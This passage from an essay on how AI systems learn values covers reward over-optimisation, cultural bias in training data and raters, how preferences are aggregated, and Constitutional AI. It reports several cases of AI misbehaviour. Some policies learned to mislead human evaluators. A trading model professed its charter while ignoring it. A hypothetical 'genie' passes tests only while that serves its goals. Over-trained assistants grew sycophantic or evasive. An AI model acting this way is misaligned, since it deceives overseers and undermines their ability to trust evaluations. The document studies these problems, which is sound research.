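The experiments on over-optimisation weaken a part of Barnett's case that the discussion mostly passed over. He describes the function he has in mind as one that could be optimised safely, and cites GPT-4's answers to ordinary questions as evidence that it is achievable. But a language model that scores outcomes for another system is a reward model. Gao and colleagues' reward models also judged ordinary answers well enough to be useful, and still failed under heavy optimisation. Even human-level judgement may not be enough, because Wen, Zhong and colleagues' policies learned to mislead humans.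 Barnett could reply that people do not need a perfect function, only one good enough to prevent disaster, and that developers can limit how hard a system optimises it.

Evidence can settle some of this dispute. Researchers can test how well a model's moral judgements match people's on new cases, and an experiment like Gao's could measure how much optimisation those judgements withstand. Researchers can also test whether a model acts on the values it states. Baines and colleagues' trading model kept endorsing its charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it, so a model's knowledge of a value doesn't guarantee that it will act on it.

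Deciding what would count as evidence of caring is harder. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not hold them, since no one can reliably read a model's motives. Another, Vojta Kovařík, thought that current models do care about their users' preferences in some sense, and that the main question is whether more powerful ones would care robustly. By that he meant that they would have no conflicting goals, would apply those preferences correctly in new situations, and would keep to them under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without relying on separate filters, make models resist attempts to trick them into misbehaving.

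Kovařík's version is more useful because experiments can check each of his conditions in existing models, though not in a system much more capable than its testers. Bensinger's genie would give the right answers and behave well as long as that served its own objective, so passing such tests is weaker evidence the better a system is at recognising them.

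## Who decides which values are learned

Even a model that reliably acted on the values it had learned would be acting on particular people's values. Values elicited from a pretrained model come from whoever wrote the pretraining text, while values learned from comparisons come from the raters, the people who instruct them, and the models that produce the answers the raters compare.

### Whose writing a base model learns from

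Most of the text used for pretraining is in English. French made up only 0.16% of the training data for Llama 2, according to the technical report that Termignon and colleagues cite.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on moral dilemmas in six languages. In one dataset, speakers of each language had judged the dilemmas separately, so the scores measure how well the models agree with those speakers. The models' F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

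These differences don't prove that the models apply English speakers' morals everywhere. A model may understand Hindi less well, or the Hindi annotators may have disagreed more with one another. On a set of Chinese dilemmas with Chinese annotators' answers, the models did best in Russian, which neither English nor Chinese values would explain. Some of the models had also been through post-training, so raters may have added to the skew.

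The models' reasons are somewhat better evidence. Farid and colleagues found that one model's explanations were based mainly on consequences in every language except Hindi, where they were based mainly on duty. Across the models, choices had little consistent relation to the moral values that annotators in each language reported. Answers in a given language mostly shared phrases with training documents in that language, so local text was available, but the models seem to have applied much the same moral ideas across languages. The researchers acknowledge that shared phrases don't show which documents shaped a judgement.

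*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with surveys of up to 55 countries on issues such as divorce and euthanasia. The models portrayed moral opinion as more uniform and more liberal than the surveys did. A developer who elicits "what people think is wrong" from a model may therefore get the opinion of the people who write most online. The differences between Llama and Gemma over freedom and love suggest that the choice of base model also affects which values are learned, but developers presumably choose base models for other reasons.

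### Who the raters are and what they can choose

Comparisons ought to have the advantage that a company can choose its raters, but the groups hired have often been small, as they were for InstructGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant. Public voting sites reach more people, but their visitors select themselves. Only 1.5% of the conversations in a large public dataset from Chatbot Arena are in French. The French government runs a similar site where 89% of prompts are in French, but it doesn't ask voters who they are. Schools and universities use the site heavily, so its votes may not represent the French public either.

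Even a representative panel can only choose between the answers it sees. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed this with 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that expressed different values. The researchers placed each person on two scales from cross-cultural research, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both.

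The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the answers fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of the human scores. Some of the spread in human scores is probably due to chance, because each person saw only about seven requests per scale while the models answered all of them. But the models' answers were so similar that chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

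This affects what preference data can teach. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The models could evidently produce traditional answers but did not do so by default. Hiring religious raters would achieve little if every answer they compared was secular.

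### Averaging raters who want different things

Raters who disagree still contribute to a single reward. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns when the data omit "hidden context", which is information that affects people's choices, such as who they are or what they are trying to achieve. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

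Suppose raters compare three replies to the grieving user. One is secular, one is mixed (it gives the same advice and mentions faith), and one is purely religious. From best to worst, 60% of raters rank them secular, mixed, religious, and the other 40% rank them mixed, religious, secular.

| Reply | Preferred to secular | Preferred to mixed | Preferred to religious | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
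| Secular | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Religious | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixed reply wins, although 60% of raters prefer the secular one to it. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put the mixed reply about 0.3 above the secular one, which implies that 58% of raters prefer the mixed reply, when only 40% do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes this known weakness of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head.

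The winner also depends on which replies are available. No rater ranks the religious reply first, but without it the secular reply would have won by 60% to 40%. The source of the candidate replies therefore has some influence over the result, and that source is usually a language model with the narrow range that Zhang and colleagues found.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. If the majority claimed to prefer the religious reply to the mixed one, the mixed reply's count would fall to 40% and the secular reply would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but organised voters on a public site might.

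Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users are too well off to want information about the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students. Suppose reading about the grant annoys each of these users by 1 unit, while the 20% who need it gain 50 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units on average, yet an answer that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. They add that favouring whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous too.

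The theorem holds only approximately for real reward models, because they are trained on few of the possible answers and generalise from them. But the researchers found a related problem in HH-RLHF, where the hidden context is whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of prompts. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

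As a remedy, they trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the lowest scores gives the most critical raters something close to a veto. That seems sensible for dangerous requests, but the researchers chose the rule themselves and could not have derived it from any amount of preference data.

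### Describing values and endorsing them

Even a model that perfectly predicted what people call good would only describe how they use the word. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) calls moral foundations theory a descriptive theory of human morality, and a direction for "sanctity" in a model's activations is descriptive in the same way. It may show that many people would condemn an act as impure, but not whether anyone should avoid it. A model trained only on text from 1800 might learn accurately what people then meant by "a good wife", but few people today would want an assistant to give advice based on that concept.

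One could conclude that this gap defeats elicitation. Better probes and more coherent labels improve the description of human values, but they give no reason to adopt it. Where writers disagree, the model contains several descriptions. A method may select one with high confidence, as some did with political claims, but that doesn't show that the selected description should be adopted.

This argument applies to comparisons as well. A comparison records what someone picked, and a reward model learns patterns in those choices, including habits that the raters would disown. A rater who picks an answer does approve of it at least for the moment, while a novelist who writes a bigot's speech need not approve of any of it. But people also commit themselves in writing, such as in court judgments and apologies, and a model may learn to tell these from a character's opinions. Approving of one reply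 also doesn't mean agreeing that a model with millions of users should follow the same standard.

With either method, somebody has to decide that the standard should guide the model. How controversial that decision is depends on the concept. Nearly everyone who calls an act cruel thinks that this counts against it, so few people would dispute telling a model to avoid cruelty. Many more would dispute telling it to avoid what is "unnatural". Elicitation is easier to defend as a way of applying a standard that people have chosen than as a way of choosing one.

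### Stating the standard in words

With written principles, people state the standard and the model applies it using its own understanding of the words. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known version, *Constitutional AI*, at Anthropic. They wrote 16 principles in ordinary language to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm.

The process starts with an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful. In one example, a user asks it for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. The researchers prompt it to say what is harmful, unethical or illegal about its reply, and it answers that hacking is an invasion of privacy. They then prompt it to rewrite the reply, which now advises against hacking. They repeat the critique and revision for up to four revisions, drawing a principle at random each time. Finally, they fine-tune a base model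 on the revised replies, together with helpful replies to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of many provocative prompts. Another model, usually a base model, is given both answers and a principle for choosing between them, such as picking the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label for training a reward model. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the reward model learns to predict an 80% preference for the first answer instead of 100%. The researchers trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

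The resulting assistant was much less evasive than one trained on human labels for harm, and crowdworkers judged it less harmful. But the test favoured the new assistant, because the researchers now told workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, while the human labels came from an earlier project whose instructions had probably rewarded evasion. The result is therefore weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do. The project offers better evidence that written standards are easy to revise. When the new assistant became too accusatory, the researchers rewrote some principles, and its answers seemed to improve without new human labels.

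The method did not prevent over-optimisation. With too much training, the assistant added stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

Using more principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores of revised answers. This suggests that the model relied mostly on a general concept of harm from its earlier training, and that the exact wording of the principles mattered less.

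### One general principle or many specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how far a constitution could rely on that general concept. They reduced the constitution to roughly one idea, "do what's best for humanity", in nine wordings. One wording was to choose the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

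In the cleanest comparison, a base model with 175 billion parameters labelled the same pairs of answers under two constitutions, one with the general principle and one with principles against five specific traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. A reward model trained on the trait-specific labels was slightly better at rejecting such traits, but one trained on the general-principle labels came close on many of them. The second model did worst on an AI's insistence on its own identity, choosing the intended answer nearly 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that this trait is less clearly linked to the good of humanity.

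A reward model trained on 97,706 pairs labelled under the general principle alone was better at picking the less harmful of two answers than one trained on human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that training can rely largely on a base model's own concept of harm, at least in clear cases. The test contained only pairs on which four crowdworkers agreed, so it provides little evidence about disputed ones. The general principle worked well against the problematic traits only with the largest reward model, at 175 billion parameters, and not at 52 billion.

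The principle was also less general than it sounds. Several of its nine wordings mention threats to humanity or an AI that puts its own interests first, which gives the model specific things to look for. The principle did not explain what makes an answer useful, and an assistant trained only on these labels became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers added an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness, the assistant was about as helpful as one trained with the original constitution and nearly as harmless.

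Kundu and colleagues see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the model to interpret the principle, because they expect its interpretation to depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before deployment. More specific principles give developers more control, but words such as "harmful" and "ethical" still need interpreting. Developers could measure the problem by translating a principle into several languages, having a base model label the same pairs of answers under each version, and counting how many labels change. Farid and colleagues' results suggest that some labels would change.

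### Who writes and checks the principles

Companies now use written standards outside experiments. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Outsiders can read these documents and object to them. Preference data is much harder for them to scrutinize because, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues point out, nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, even when a company releases them.

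*Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that approaches like Constitutional AI could make alignment more democratic, but whether they do depends on who writes the principles. Anthropic's researchers chose the original principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and said that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Publishing a constitution lets people criticise the choice of principles without giving them a say in it.

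People also wrote over 42,000 provocative prompts and the sample critiques that showed the model what to do, supplied every helpfulness label, and compared the finished assistants. Checking the finished model is probably the hardest of these jobs to hand over to a model, because one that misreads a principle may make the same mistake when it grades the results. People can fail at it too, as OpenAI did when it released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite having written principles against flattery.

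Putting written principles into pretraining, as the 2026 experiments did, would give whoever writes them even more influence. In Constitutional AI, a company writes the principles, but the model learns what "harmful" means largely from text by millions of people who never worked there. If the company also writes the text from which the model learns the word, its choices will shape both the standard and how the model interprets it.
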